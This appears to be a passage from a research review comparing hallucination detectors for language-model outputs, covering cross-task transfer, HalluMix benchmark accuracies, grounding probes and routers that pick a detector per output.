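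Some of that gain comes from flagging more tokens. On error-free programs, the share of flagged tokens rose from about 1% to 5% on CodeElo and 6% on LiveCodeBench-Lite. Both detectors use a threshold of 0.5, and lowering it for the detector trained on mathematics might close part of the gap.

The comparison omits Qwen3-8B's performance on code before any training, so it is also unclear how much the mathematics training helped with code. On Math-500, the untrained model already had an error score of 49.45. The detector trained on mathematics did even worse on programs by another model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, with error scores of 22 and 28. Mixed training raised these to 68 and 57, but the mixture included code by Gemini, so the training data matched the test in both the task and the model that generated the code.

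Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that training a detector on mixed data helps mainly with the kind of variation in the mix. They combined false replies from several models in the training data while keeping the dataset the same size. The average F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.878 on replies from models not used in training, but fell slightly on unfamiliar tasks, from 0.867 to 0.858.

When the task changed, their detectors' F1 fell by 0.071 without mixing and 0.066 with it, though all three tasks were conversations. Although these drops seem small, they may have removed nearly all the detectors' advantage over flagging every reply as false. Three-quarters of the replies in each dataset were false, so flagging every reply would score 0.857 if the test sets had the same balance and F1 refers to the false replies.

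### General detectors on documents

The case for general detectors is stronger when the tasks are similar. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples of question answering, summarization and natural language inference (NLI), in which the detector judges whether a short text supports a statement. The benchmark contains no code. Detectors fine-tuned to find hallucinations did not generally beat general-purpose models with suitable prompts.

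The table gives average accuracy across each task's datasets, calculated from the published results. Quotient Detections and Ragas prompt general-purpose models, while the others are fine-tuned.

| Detector | NLI | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Ragas | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Lynx | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| HHEM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

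MiniCheck is the best of the seven detectors on NLI and the worst on summaries. It checks one sentence at a time, so it can't match "she" to a name in an earlier sentence. Lynx and HHEM process the whole text and do better on long summaries.

The way the benchmark was built may exaggerate these differences. Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to each faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones, so a detector confused by irrelevant text would mostly raise false alarms. They made the hallucinated summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents, and such a mismatch is easier to detect than a single wrong detail. They also work for Quotient AI, whose detector had the highest overall accuracy.

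In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained one detector for RAGTruth's three tasks (questions, summaries and structured data). A separate model, the observer, reads the supplied text, the question and the finished answer. They averaged the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, reduced them to 512 numbers, and fit a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled answers. Since the observer didn't write the answer, the same probe works on answers from any model.

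With a 14-billion-parameter observer, the probe's AUROC is 0.894 on all answers pooled, but averages 0.859 within tasks. The pooled AUROC is inflated because hallucination rates vary across tasks, from 18% to 64%. Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect-large's raised the AUROC to 0.924 pooled and 0.901 within tasks.

This probe clearly does more than recognize the task, unlike the linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth. But the within-task scores may be somewhat inflated too, because they still combine answers from six models with hallucination rates from 9% to 56%.

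The same kind of probe transferred unevenly to HaluEval, another benchmark. Depending on the observer, it scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Summarization was one of its training tasks, so training on a task doesn't guarantee good results on every dataset for that task.

More training data from another task didn't make up for the mismatch with the test task. Probes trained on 100,000 to 428,619 question-answering examples without supplied documents scored 0.16 to 0.24 lower on RAGTruth than probes trained on the 15,090 matching examples. The two groups also differed in other ways, most of all in the reduction to 512 numbers. The gap was 0.08 to 0.21 when the matching probes didn't use that reduction.

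### Separate detectors, a mixed detector or a router

Labeling data is the main burden of building a separate detector for each task. Running several detectors can take little extra memory or compute. Each of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes is a 4 to 11 megabyte file that takes under an hour to fit, and several probes could share one observer. Fine-tuned detectors usually take more memory and training.

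A mixed detector needs only one model, but adding a task means retraining it on the combined data. Min and colleagues tried to avoid the retraining by training separate detectors and averaging their weights, which lowered the error score on mathematics from 65 to 49. Some other ways of merging the weights did worse on responses from Gemini, and one flagged 73% of the tokens in correct mathematics solutions.

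Even a detector trained on many tasks may need a different threshold for each one. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) set thresholds on TruthfulQA, where 93% of the answers from four small models were wrong, and applied them to multiple-choice science questions, where 2.5% were wrong. The average F1 was 0.06, about the same as flagging every answer.

The third option is a router, which picks a detector for each output. Based on the HalluMix results, a router that used MiniCheck for NLI and Lynx for questions and summaries would have an average accuracy of 0.88 over the three tasks, compared with 0.81 for the best single detector. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the router always identifies the task correctly, and it uses the same results to choose the detectors and to evaluate them.

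The routers measured in published work use other criteria. Cherif's router estimates how risky a question is. It sends 40% of questions to an NLI model, which needs no extra answers, and the rest to two methods that each require five. This cuts the average from five extra answers to three. The estimated AUROC is 0.634, compared with 0.688 for always using the best method. This estimate is the average of the three methods' overall AUROCs, weighted by how often the router uses each. A real router has to rank scores from different methods against one another, so its AUROC could be higher or lower.

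Rathmayr and colleagues tested a router that runs a text detector first and uses the probe only when the detector's result is uncertain. The router raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect-large but lowered F1 at the best threshold by 0.026 to 0.042, because the two detectors distribute their scores differently and no single threshold suited both. Averaging their scores on every answer improved both measures, raising AUROC by 0.051 to 0.060. This requires running both models each time, which takes roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per answer in parallel.

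A router could also match detectors to types of error, such as missing knowledge or unstable reasoning. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) relates these error types to the detectors that suit them, but its labels are assigned in hindsight and aren't meant for choosing a detector in advance.

A brief search found no evaluation of a router that sends programs to be tested and factual claims to be checked by web search. Telling a program from prose is easy, but one response often contains both. Dasu and colleagues collected working programs with false comments. To catch these, a router would have to split the response and check the claims separately from the code.
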